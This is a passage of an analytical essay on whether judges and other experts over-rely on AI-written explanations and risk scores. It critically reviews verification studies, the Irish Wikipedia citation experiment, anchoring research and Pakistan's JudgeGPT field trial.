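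The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in wrong answers caught is far too large to be. People who read explanations were the fastest and accepted almost every answer. Those who saw three paragraphs of the original text caught about twice as many errors and took only about eight seconds longer.

The comparison is somewhat biased against explanations. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong, but told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants therefore had good reason to mistake advocacy for an independent check. But a court could easily create the same impression by asking a model to confirm its own draft.

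The three groups were about equally accurate on single facts, such as a location, but people with explanations did worse than those with the full text when the answer was a list or a summary drawn from several parts of the article. Legal memos consist largely of such lists and summaries.

Readers may not open the sources they are given. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues on explanations and links, participants opened a source in about a quarter of the cases where they had one. When the AI was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, and took about twice as long. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people opened sources.

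Other studies also suggest that people can check a model's output and still catch few errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, yet over-reliance persisted. Participants mostly looked for agreement between sources, and they counted the chatbot as one of them. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), researchers asked people how they verified a model's output, and one answered, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". People who check this way will miss errors in fluent text that seems right to them.

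A citation can discourage checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a literature review, distinguishes features that make an answer easier to verify from features that make it look more authoritative. A citation can do both, and several of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

In everyday use, chatbots often give readers no link to check. Biswas and Lin analyzed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. The chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these exchanges but included a web address in only 1.33%. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7%. Some of the others may have checked the answer elsewhere, but the transcripts wouldn't show that.

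Few of the people in these studies had a judge's training or reasons to be careful. Training in verifying sources might also help, and the judges in the Pakistani field trial received some. But a judge's expertise helps most in areas of law she knows well, where she least needs a memo.

### Better models and harder errors

Checking will matter less as models improve if they make fewer errors and the remaining ones are no harder to spot. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested the second condition on math and general knowledge questions. They asked whether a reader could tell if an answer was right, first from the answer alone and then with the model's justification. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a reader who accepts every answer doesn't score higher when the model is more accurate.

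Across seven models, those with the most accurate answers tended to have the least useful justifications, mainly when their answers were wrong. One small model's justifications for wrong answers in school arithmetic also became less useful after it was trained on which responses people prefer. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers that had fooled the reader when it saw the answer alone. The justification exposed the error in 72% of these cases before the training and 60% afterward. They suspect that this training makes all justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

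The "readers" were mostly other language models. In a check on competition math, 19 students were 83.6% accurate without justifications and 80.9% accurate with them, so the justifications did not help. Better models also make their mistakes on harder questions, where errors are harder to spot, and the measure only partly corrects for this. The findings are therefore only suggestive for judges, but they give no reason to expect a better model's legal errors to be easy to see.

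The attempts to fix the problem may be more useful to courts. New information helped, for example from comparing several of the model's attempts at the same math problem or from an outside fact-check. Rewording the justifications did not help, and neither did having the model express its confidence more accurately. For a court, the nearest equivalent to new information would be inexpensive software that looks up each citation in a database or, at greater expense, a second person who researches the question independently.

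### The default-judgment study in Los Angeles

Worledge and colleagues built a legal tool to address this problem. When a defendant doesn't respond to a debt collection lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff are supposed to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The Los Angeles County Superior Court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year. Its attorneys have about four minutes for each, and a case file averages around 55 pages.

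Court review doesn't catch every error. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have had to correct first. A tool in this court should therefore be compared with hurried staff, who also make mistakes.

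The tool splits each requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. For each question, it retrieves the most relevant pages, and the model picks out quotations and tables that help answer it. Ordinary software then searches for each quotation in the original file. It discards any that it can't find and replaces the rest with the exact wording from the file. The model writes its recommendation ("Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied") and a short explanation only after this check. The reviewer sees both, along with the quotations and a link to the page each one comes from.

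This procedure nearly rules out invented quotations and makes a misread record easy to detect, because the reviewer can compare the explanation with the quotation beside it. It offers less protection against omissions. If the search misses the page with the contrary evidence, the reviewer will see accurate quotations that support the wrong conclusion.

To test the tool, Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without it, allowing up to 10 minutes per case. The analysis covers 204 case reviews in each group. Students with the tool were more accurate and spent 25.9% less time on the average requirement.

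| Requirement | Without the tool | Tool alone | With the tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 18% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 24% |

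(The other two requirements, a sworn declaration and proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt, were easy for everyone.)

The pattern fits the maze experiments. Accuracy improved most on the first three requirements, which call for searching many pages for a particular fact. The fact takes a long time to find but only seconds to confirm once somebody has pointed to the page. Tracing who owned the debt takes more reasoning, and the tool saved less time there.

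It is less clear how much the students' checking contributed. Averaged over all seven requirements, students were about 88% accurate without the tool and 94% with it, but someone who accepted every recommendation without reading the file would have scored about 93%. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the tool's mistakes. If so, they must also have rejected a fair number of correct recommendations, or their final accuracy would have been higher.

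The defects that matter most to a defendant are those that should have prevented judgment, and only 11 of the 204 reviews involved one. Students caught 8 of these without the tool and 9 with it. The clearest gain was in cases where the amount should have been lower, where students caught 11 of 18 errors without the tool and 17 of 18 with it.

The requirements were close to ideal for checking, because nearly all of them depended on facts in the file. None required finding an authority that the creditor had left out or judging what was fair to the debtor. The students also had more than twice as long per case as the court's own attorneys. Those attorneys might check fewer of the quotations, or they might use the time they saved to check more. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study in the court.

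## How judges respond to written analysis and to numbers

The second view assumes that judges react to fluent prose much like the members of the public and students in the experiments, although judges have far more practice with arguments. It also assumes that numbers have little influence on judges. That may be true of risk scores at bail hearings, but in experiments judges have changed their sentences and awards after seeing a number irrelevant to the case.

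### Wikipedia articles in Irish judgments

The best field evidence on judges and written analysis comes from an experiment that ended before ChatGPT existed. At the start of 2019, Wikipedia had articles on only nine Irish Supreme Court decisions. Law students and lecturers at Maynooth University wrote 154 more (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022, *Trial by Internet*). The researchers paired cases from the same year and area of law that had similar numbers of earlier citations, then published one randomly chosen article from each pair and held back the other. The judges did not know about the experiment.

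A Google search for the name of a case nearly always returned the published article first, and by January 2022 the 77 articles had 56,733 views in total.

Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, counted how often later judgments cited each case up to the end of 2020. The table shows the additional rise in citations for cases with a published article, compared with the other cases.

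| Court that wrote the later judgment | Extra citations per case per month | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All three courts | 0.122 (up 23%) | 0.074 |
| High Court | 0.129 (up 66%) | below 0.001 |
| Court of Appeal | −0.003 | 0.885 |
| Supreme Court | −0.005 | 0.931 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the articles had no effect.)

The whole effect came from the High Court, where a published article brought its case about one extra citation every eight months. The increase across all courts could be chance, although MIT News had described an earlier estimate as statistically significant. The High Court result is much firmer, because it did not depend on any single pair of cases and the researchers had predicted that the effect would be strongest in courts that hear cases first. However, 66 of the 77 articles went online only in May 2020, so most of the evidence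 covers about seven months of a pandemic, when the courts were deciding fewer cases.

Thompson and colleagues suspect that High Court judges relied on Wikipedia because they had less time than appeal judges. The High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the two higher courts. It also has to establish the facts, which the appeal courts mostly take as given. But appeal judges may have less need to look up the Supreme Court's decisions because they know them better, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

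The researchers also tested whether judges borrowed language from the articles. They compared the words in each judgment with the words in the article about the case it cited, giving more weight to unusual words. The score is 0 if the two texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Publishing an article raised the score by 0.009 to 0.015, depending on the statistical model. The increase was about as large when the researchers removed quotations from the articles, so shared quotations alone do not explain it.

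Word overlap increased by only about a hundredth of a point, and in some versions of the analysis the increase was not statistically significant. The 2022 paper argued that a judge who echoed a Wikipedia author's analysis would have "outsourced the structure of her argument to the internet". Such a small increase is weak evidence that judges did this.

### Whether judges read the articles themselves

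The articles could have influenced the judgments through the lawyers. If a barrister found a case on Wikipedia and cited it in her brief, the judge might have cited it too without seeing the article. The lawyers' filings were not readily available, so Thompson and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in how the judges used the cases.

The researchers reasoned that if lawyers on both sides were using Wikipedia to find support, the judge would adopt some of their cases and distinguish others. Both supporting citations and negative ones, to cases she declines to follow, should then increase. If the judge or her staff were looking for support while writing the judgment, only supporting citations should increase. In the High Court, supporting citations rose by 0.017 per case per month, and negative ones by only 0.001.

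One would expect supporting citations to increase more than negative ones even if the lawyers were responsible for all the extra citations, because before the experiment these cases had on average about seven times as many supporting citations as negative ones. The difference between the two increases was also only marginally significant (p = 0.083). More than four-fifths of the extra citations were neutral, meaning that the judge mentioned the case as part of the legal background.

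Cases whose articles had more views were also cited more. That could be because judges were reading the articles, or because a case became relevant to several new lawsuits and everyone involved looked it up. Thompson and colleagues conclude that at least some of the effect came directly from judges or their staff. The data don't establish this, but it is plausible, since a judge who searched for a case by name would have found the article at the top of the results.

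### Extra citations and changed decisions

The experiment measured citations and wording, but not who won. A High Court judge who had already decided for a bank might have found one more supporting Supreme Court case on Wikipedia, cited it, and made the same order she would have made without it. The 2022 paper calls this use of Wikipedia confirmatory. The judge starts with a theory of the case and looks up earlier decisions to see whether they fit, which is close to the third view.

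The result is still a problem for the first view. The Wikipedia articles changed which precedents appeared in a busy court's judgments, even though they had no named author or official standing and a judge would have been embarrassed to admit relying on one. Their influence therefore can't have come from the protection against blame that may explain why judges follow official recommendations.

The experiment also gives only limited support to the second view. The articles summarized old cases and did not recommend how to decide new ones. Students wrote them under the supervision of law lecturers, so most were probably accurate, and citing a relevant Supreme Court decision more often may have improved the judgments. The experiment had no articles with planted errors and no group of judges who received a number instead.

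Language models now produce much the same kind of text. Thompson and colleagues point out that vLex, a commercial legal database, uses them to summarize judgments. A judge might well trust a summary in a professional database more than one on Wikipedia, so these summaries could have a larger effect on citations.

### Risk reports in words and in numbers

Psychologists who study how experts should describe the risk of violence have compared words with numbers more directly. This is a practical question for them because a court deciding whether to commit someone to a hospital may hear a percentage from one expert and a description of the person from another.

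In *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making in Capital Sentencing* (2001), Daniel Krauss and Bruce Sales tested how mock jurors responded to expert testimony about whether a convicted murderer would be dangerous in the future. Some heard a clinician's opinion, and others heard testimony based on an actuarial instrument, which estimates risk from statistics much as the PSA does. The clinician's opinion influenced the mock jurors more.

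The second view would predict this, but the clinician's opinion differed from the instrument's result in more than its use of prose. A juror might give weight to the opinion because it seemed to be about this particular defendant, while the instrument described people like the defendant. A language model's memo has some of that advantage because it discusses the defendant's own file, but it lacks a clinician's professional standing.

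Nicholas Scurich, John Monahan and Richard John came closer to isolating the effect of reasons in *Innumeracy and Unpacking* (2012). They asked people eligible for jury service to decide whether to commit someone on the basis of an actuarial risk estimate, and varied how many of the underlying risk factors participants saw. Participants were more likely to apply the estimate to the individual when they saw six factors than when they saw three. The extra factors made a difference only for people who described themselves as poor with numbers.

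If judges respond in the same way, adding reasons to a risk score would increase its influence on some judges but not others. A number and an explanation would also work better together than either does alone, a possibility missing from both the first and second views.

Even professionals who assess dangerous patients can respond differently to the same risk when it is worded differently. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. 21% of the clinicians refused when they read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, compared with 41% when they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would commit one. A common explanation is that the second wording, unlike a percentage, makes people picture 20 violent patients.

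None of these three experiments used judges, and few studies directly compare how judges respond to numeric and written risk reports. In a 2006 study, Jaime Kwartner and colleagues asked judges which ways of communicating risk they preferred, but people can prefer one format and respond more strongly to another. The sentencing experiment by Skeem and her co-authors used judges, but it compared having risk information with not having it, rather than two ways of presenting it.

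### Irrelevant numbers

There is more research on how judges respond to numbers, most of it about anchoring, the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just considered. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack asked German legal professionals to sentence a fictional shoplifter. Each participant first rolled a pair of dice, loaded to total either 3 or 9, and treated the total as the number of months the prosecutor wanted. Participants who rolled a 9 gave sentences averaging about eight months, and those who rolled a 3 averaged about five. The difference between the average sentences was close to half the difference between the rolls.

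The participants knew that the number came from dice, so they had no reason to think it contained information about the case. Distrust of the source gave them little protection here, although the first view assumes that such distrust protects judges from bad advice.

Experienced American judges are susceptible too. For *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich gave 167 federal magistrate judges a personal injury case. The defendant was clearly at fault, so the judges only had to set the damages. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss, which claimed the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of lawsuit in federal court. The motion had no merit because the plaintiff's injuries were obviously worth far more. Judges who had not seen the motion awarded an average of $1,249,000, while those who had seen it awarded an average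 of $882,000, or 29% less.

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), a meta-analysis of such experiments by Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues, also found a substantial average effect. So there is little doubt that numbers can influence legal decisions, at least in experiments with invented cases.

*Inside the Judicial Mind* also found that judges were about as prone as other people to anchoring and to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. They did better than others on two other tests, one of which measured whether framing a choice as a gain or a loss changed their answer. Legal training seems to protect against some errors but not others, so one can't assume either that judges will resist fluent prose or that they will respond to it as the public does.

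Irrelevant text can also influence judges, as the mention of a bribe did in Liu's sentencing experiment in China. In both the dice and bribe experiments, judges were choosing a sentence length, which they could adjust by a few months at a time.

### Decisions on a scale and decisions between two options

Suppose a judge releases defendants whose risk of arrest she puts below 30%. She estimates one defendant's risk at 10%, and a tool's estimate is 40%. She weights the two equally, revises her estimate to 25%, and still releases him. An observer who records only her decision will conclude that she ignored the tool.

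Suppose the same judge is awarding damages. She has $100,000 in mind, and a memo suggests $200,000. If she again gives the advice half the weight, she awards $150,000, and the observer sees a large effect even though she treated both pieces of advice the same way.

A yes-or-no decision changes only when advice moves a judge across her threshold, so most shifts in her opinion don't show in her decisions. This may partly explain why risk scores seem weak and anchors seem strong. The judge in Dane County is estimated to have switched in about 19% of disagreements with the PSA, but may have taken it quite seriously in cases where it could not change the outcome. The 19% therefore doesn't measure how much weight the judge gave the PSA.

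Risk scores are also at a disadvantage because they are on a different scale from the decision. A judge has to translate a PSA score of 4 out of 6 into conditions of release or an amount of bail, whereas the prosecutor's demand in the dice experiment was already in months. Advice may be most influential when a judge can adopt it directly, as with a recommended sentence or a proposed amount of damages.

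Written reasoning can also give a judge a number of this kind. A draft judgment that analyzes a worker's injuries for ten pages and then awards $180,000 contains both an argument and an anchor. If judges who read it made higher awards, the cause might be the argument or the figure alone. Researchers who compared the effect of such drafts on damages with the effect of risk scores on release could easily attribute the number's influence to the prose.

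The evidence therefore doesn't support ranking prose above numbers in general. Written reasoning is more likely to have the greater influence when a judge chooses between two outcomes, because a number has to be far from her own estimate to make a difference, while a new argument might change her mind completely. When she sets a sentence or damages, a figure without reasons may have more effect than a careful memo that doesn't suggest a figure.

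### Law students reading complaints

Only a few experiments have given output from a language model to readers with legal training. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 students from nine American law schools each read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. One group saw a one-sentence summary by a model that the legal publisher Thomson Reuters already used commercially. A second group saw shading on the words that had most influenced the model's summary, a third saw both, and a fourth had no help.

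Shading alone reduced the average time from about 22 minutes to 16, with no loss of accuracy. Summaries alone had no measurable effect. Students who had both took longer than those who had only the shading.

The students' views on whether the plaintiff should win are more relevant to judges. The summaries stated the plaintiff's allegations as facts. One began, "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race". Students who saw the summaries rated the plaintiffs' cases no more favorably than those who did not, even though this wording might have made a reader who was easily swayed by prose more sympathetic to the plaintiff.

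This result is mildly reassuring about legally trained readers, but the test was weak. A single sentence that repeated what the complaint already said gave the students no new reason to agree with it. Each group had only about 50 students, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Nielsen and colleagues also chose only from the 58 summaries, out of 100, that two attorneys had both rated as ready to publish, so the students never saw an obviously bad one. The data are from early 2022, and the model was far less capable of arguing a case than current models are.

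Nielsen and colleagues also cite a study by Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz in which a newer model helped weaker law students more than stronger ones on exams. Choi and Schwarcz suggested that such help might make the best students perform worse. If the same is true of judges, those who know an area of law well would benefit least from a model's analysis of it, and might do worse with it.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

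Like judges, doctors have years of training, are responsible for their decisions, and often have to choose between competing explanations of the same facts. Researchers have also deliberately given doctors wrong advice, but nobody appears to have done this with judges using written legal analysis.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with doctors trained in AI. They diagnosed patients from written descriptions and could consult or ignore a language model's advice. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice that the researchers had altered to include some deliberate errors. The second group scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the doctors' medical expertise and AI training did not fully protect them from the errors.

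But the trial had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of the mistakes came from over-reliance. Error-free advice may have helped doctors score higher than they would have on their own, which would explain part of the gap. All of the doctors received written advice, so the trial also can't show whether the prose made the errors more persuasive.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans and varied the form of the advice. One group worked alone. The others saw advice from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

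| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | Gave GPT-4's answer when it and its explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The last column matters most for the second view. Step-by-step reasoning made the advice three times as long (189 words compared with 63), but radiologists gave the wrong answer about equally often with and without it.

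The formats are hard to compare directly because the form of the request changed GPT-4's answers. It was wrong in four cases when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave only a diagnosis, and seven when it ranked five possibilities. The percentages in the last column therefore refer to different patients, and some mistakes may have been easier to spot. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without any advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect on accuracy. The experiment therefore gives little support to the fear that reasoning misleads experts, and its evidence that reasoning helps them is weaker than the 12-point gain suggests.

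Radiologists who saw the ranked list were much more likely to adopt the first diagnosis when it was wrong. This is surprising because the list gave them alternatives to consider, which might have been expected to protect them as hearing both sides is supposed to protect a judge. Listing five diagnoses may have made the advice look thorough. Another possible reason is that the seven cases GPT-4 got wrong in this format included some that radiologists also found hard.

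An older style of advice misled radiologists far more. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a numbered scale for how suspicious a scan looks. For each scan, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten scans, to build their trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

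When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The advice was only a category, with no reasons, yet it misled even the very experienced radiologists. Like the months in the dice experiment, it was on the same scale as their own answer, so they could adopt it directly. According to the review, none of the studies it found directly tested whether fluent text makes such errors more likely.

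A radiologist may also have good reason to think software can see something in a scan that she can't. A judge reads the same file as the language model and was trained to read it, so she should be slower to assume the model has noticed something she missed, at least when the file is short. With a file of 5,000 pages, which she can't read closely, her position is more like the radiologist's.

Expertise in the particular subject may matter more than seniority. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses written by a language model made less experienced doctors more accurate but did not help specialists. When the model's answers were biased, most of the benefit disappeared, and asking the model for further analysis did not restore it. Many judges hear cases on a wide range of subjects, so a judge with 20 years on the bench may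 be a specialist in patent disputes but close to a beginner in custody cases, where she is most likely to ask for a memo.

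## What the first field trial of a language model in courts measured

Trial judges in Pakistan need quick memos more than most judges do. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. The judges in the field trial each decided about 115 cases a month and had little help with research or drafting. In 2024, about 1.86 million cases were pending in the district courts. The pressing question there was whether a language model could help judges decide more cases.

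*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a field trial with 1,559 judges from 118 district courts in Pakistan, about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers worked with Pakistan's judicial academy to build an assistant called JudgeGPT (not the survey of the same title by Ferrari and her co-authors) and gave most of the judges access to it. They describe the trial as the first large-scale field experiment with generative AI in a national justice system. Their main finding is that courts with more JudgeGPT users resolved more cases, but this comes from comparing districts, whereas the trial randomized judges.

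### The tool and the courses

JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Its library holds 128,292 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes, cut into short passages. When a judge asks a question, a keyword search finds the ten best-matching passages, and the model writes an answer from them, with footnotes that open the source. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases it has been given. As with other tools that use retrieval, this design should make invented cases rarer, but it does less to prevent the model from misdescribing real ones. The keyword search can also miss a relevant ruling that uses different words from the question.

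| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Each course had six 90-minute evening lectures, homework and a final project. In the targeted course, judges practiced legal research, summarizing and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The control group also took a course, so any difference between the groups should not be due simply to attending one.

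In a survey about three months after the courses, 55% of the control judges said they used GPT or another AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Detection software classified about 15% of the text in the control group's opinions as AI-generated. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever tools the control judges had found for themselves, and may understate the difference between using AI and not using it.

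### Two random draws

The researchers assigned the 1,559 judges in two draws, according to their October 2024 design document, also titled *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024). In February 2024 they randomly chose 487 of the first 979 judges to register to start at once, and kept the other 492 as a control group. Under an earlier version of the plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the control group would have waited until November, when the final measurements were due, but these judges received JudgeGPT in September.

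By then another 580 judges had asked to join. In October a second draw assigned 218 of them to targeted training, 180 to generic training and 182 to the control group. So all 979 early registrants ended up in the targeted-training group, and every judge in the final control group had registered later.

Comparing the 1,197 with the 182 therefore partly compares early registrants with late ones, and the two groups already differed somewhat. Early registrants rated their confidence in their legal research at about 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, and late registrants at about 6.2. Early registrants also reported heavier workloads.

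The difference affects the survey results. In the full sample, targeted training raised the share of judges who used AI at least once or twice a week by 13 percentage points. When Mehmood and colleagues used only the 218 late registrants for the targeted-training group, the increase was 7.7 points with a standard error of 6.7, so it could easily be chance. The first draw also allowed a clean comparison between the 487 judges who had JudgeGPT from March to September 2024 and the 492 who were still waiting for it, but the researchers don't report it.

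### How much judges used it

Over 40 weeks, judges with targeted training logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent a little over 200 prompts, or about five a week. Judges with generic training logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50 prompts.

Mehmood and colleagues attribute this difference to the training, which probably explains much of it. But most of the judges with targeted training had registered early and may have been keener. Their homework also required them to use AI, so some of the prompts were coursework. Monthly prompts peaked in September 2024, when the second group of 492 judges started their course.

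Use later fell sharply. In March 2025, 692 of 1,326 registered users logged in and sent 26,495 prompts. In May 2026, 234 of 1,531 logged in and sent 3,232. These counts include a few dozen accounts for the organizers and for court secretaries. The cause of the decline is unclear. Judges may have found the answers unhelpful, or they may have moved to newer commercial models, in which case they were still using AI. Judges' use of risk scores in Virginia and Kentucky seems to have faded too, for reasons that are also unclear.

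### More cases resolved, but by whom?

Ash and Mehmood (2024) registered the trial that January in *Courts of Tomorrow* and listed case disposal rates among the outcomes they would evaluate, so they did not choose this outcome after seeing the results. But Pakistan's official statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge.

The researchers therefore gave each district an exposure share: the number of its judges who started with JudgeGPT in March 2024, divided by all the judges working there in 2023. They then tested whether districts with higher shares had larger increases in resolved cases in 2024, compared with 2021 to 2023. Their estimate is:

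extra cases resolved in the district in 2024 = 9,239 × exposure share

The median share was about 0.20, which gives 1,848 extra cases, or 6.3% of the 29,200 that an average district resolves in a year. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, "Trained judges resolve 1,848 more cases per year per district". But the researchers had no count of the cases that trained judges resolved.

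At 115 cases a month, a judge resolves 1,380 a year, so a district that resolves 29,200 a year has about 21 judges. If 20% of them had JudgeGPT, the estimate implies that about four judges resolved the 1,848 extra cases. That is roughly 440 each, about a third more than they would otherwise have resolved. The researchers also arrive at a third in their cost calculation. Each of these judges would have resolved eight or nine extra cases a week while sending JudgeGPT about five prompts a week.

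A prompt could save time on more than one case, for example if it produced a template that the judge reused. The course may also have taught judges ways of working that they applied without JudgeGPT. Even so, a third is a lot, especially since the judges with targeted training reported no significant change in their workload or in the hours they spent on research and administration.

The estimate also gives the same number of extra cases for a large district as for a small one with the same exposure share, which produces odd results in small districts:

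| Judges in the district | With JudgeGPT, at 20% | Extra cases per judge with JudgeGPT | Increase over 1,380 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (average output) | 4.2 | 440 | 32% |
| 13 (the median) | 2.6 | 711 | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1,848 | 134% |

These figures are calculated from the paper's estimates; the paper doesn't report them. One judge in a five-judge court can't plausibly have more than doubled her output by using a chatbot. The formula describes an average across very different districts, so it may not hold for each one, but the percentage gain depends heavily on the district.

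Another problem is that the exposure share, which should lie between 0 and 1, has a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 in the paper's summary statistics, though its median of 0.20 is plausible. The table may contain an error, or the official statistics may list far too few judges in some districts. If the regressions used these values, a few extreme districts could have had a very large influence on the result. However, the estimate stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time.

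### Why some districts had more JudgeGPT users

Suppose two districts have 20 judges each. In one, eight register early, and the draw gives JudgeGPT to about four of them in March, for an exposure share of 20%. In the other, two register and about one gets it, for a share of 5%. The draw for which registered judges started first was random, but a district's exposure share also depends on how many of its judges chose to register. A district where many judges volunteer for an evening course on AI may also have an energetic chief judge or a new case-management system, either of which could speed up its work.

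Mehmood and colleagues adjusted for the number of judges and vacancies in each district, but not for how many judges had registered. They did find that districts with high and low exposure shares had been similar before 2024, in their characteristics and in how their caseloads were changing. They also reshuffled the treatment assignments at random 1,000 times and found that the real estimate was unusually large by comparison. This would be strong evidence if they reshuffled the assignments among the registered judges, since every reshuffle would then preserve the number of registrations in each district. They don't report whether they did.

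2024 was also an unusual year for courts across Pakistan, which closed 5.0 million cases, up from 3.3 million in 2023, according to the official statistics. If each of the 487 judges resolved 440 extra cases, they account for about 13% of that rise. The rest had other causes, which may have affected some districts more than others. The total had also halved from 2021 to 2022, and with swings that large, the districts may not have counted cases in the same way every year.

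An alternative analysis in the paper shows how easily the national rise can distort the estimate. It uses the logarithm of the number of judges with JudgeGPT instead of their share, and finds that doubling that number goes with roughly 15,000 more resolved cases in a district. If a district went from five such judges to ten, that would be 3,000 extra cases for each additional judge, more than twice what a judge normally resolves in a year. JudgeGPT can't have caused all of that. Large districts have more judges, including more with JudgeGPT, and they probably also had the largest increases in 2024 because of their size. The main analysis is less exposed to this problem because it uses the share, which was not significantly related to a district's size beforehand.

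The exposure share excludes the second group, the 492 judges who got JudgeGPT in September 2024, but the 2024 totals include their work from September to December. Districts with many judges in the first group usually had about as many in the second, so some of the gain credited to the first group may have come from the second. Dividing the 440 extra cases by the first group's ten months with JudgeGPT gives 44 a month, a gain of 38%. Including the second group's four months lowers this to 31 a month, or 27%.

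The figures are consistent with a real gain, but a gain of a third per judge is probably too high an estimate, and the true gain could be far smaller. The Decoder suggests the reported gain is "likely a floor", because newer models write better and make fewer mistakes. A newer model might well help judges more, but that doesn't make the estimate for the model in the trial more reliable.

The figure in The Decoder's headline, a return of $38.50 for each dollar spent, is based on the same estimate. This calculation assumes that eight judges with JudgeGPT could replace ten without it, and it leaves out the labor of building and maintaining the tool. Mehmood and colleagues note that they did not observe any court saving this money.

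### Appeals and the quality of opinions

The researchers found no increase in appeals, which one might expect if judges had resolved more cases by deciding them carelessly. They counted appeals that other judges in the same district courts hear. At the median exposure share, such appeals fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19.4. This drop of less than 1% is weak evidence of a decrease, because it was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). It survived one of the milder corrections for testing several outcomes, but a stricter one raised the p-value to 0.46.

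That is weak evidence about quality. Only about 2% of resolved cases lead to such an appeal, and a litigant who can't afford one may accept a wrong judgment. The rate is also a year's appeals divided by the same year's resolved cases. When a court speeds up, resolved cases rise at once, but some of the appeals may not arrive until the following year, so the rate could fall for a while even if judgments were getting worse. Reversal rates in higher courts would be more informative, but appeals take so long in Pakistan that the researchers expect to wait several years for them.

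The researchers also assessed the opinions directly. As part of their courses, judges submitted opinions from before and after the training. A language model, GPT-5-mini, compared each judge's earlier and later opinions for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It chose the later opinion as better in 42% of comparisons in the control group and about 59% in the group with targeted training and JudgeGPT.

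To check these ratings, two Pakistani lawyers each compared the same 90 pairs of opinions without knowing which opinion in each pair was later. Leaving out ties, they agreed with each other 73.0% of the time and with GPT-5-mini 70.6% of the time. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement. Because the lawyers disagreed with each other in more than a quarter of these comparisons, their judgments are not a very firm standard for checking the ratings.

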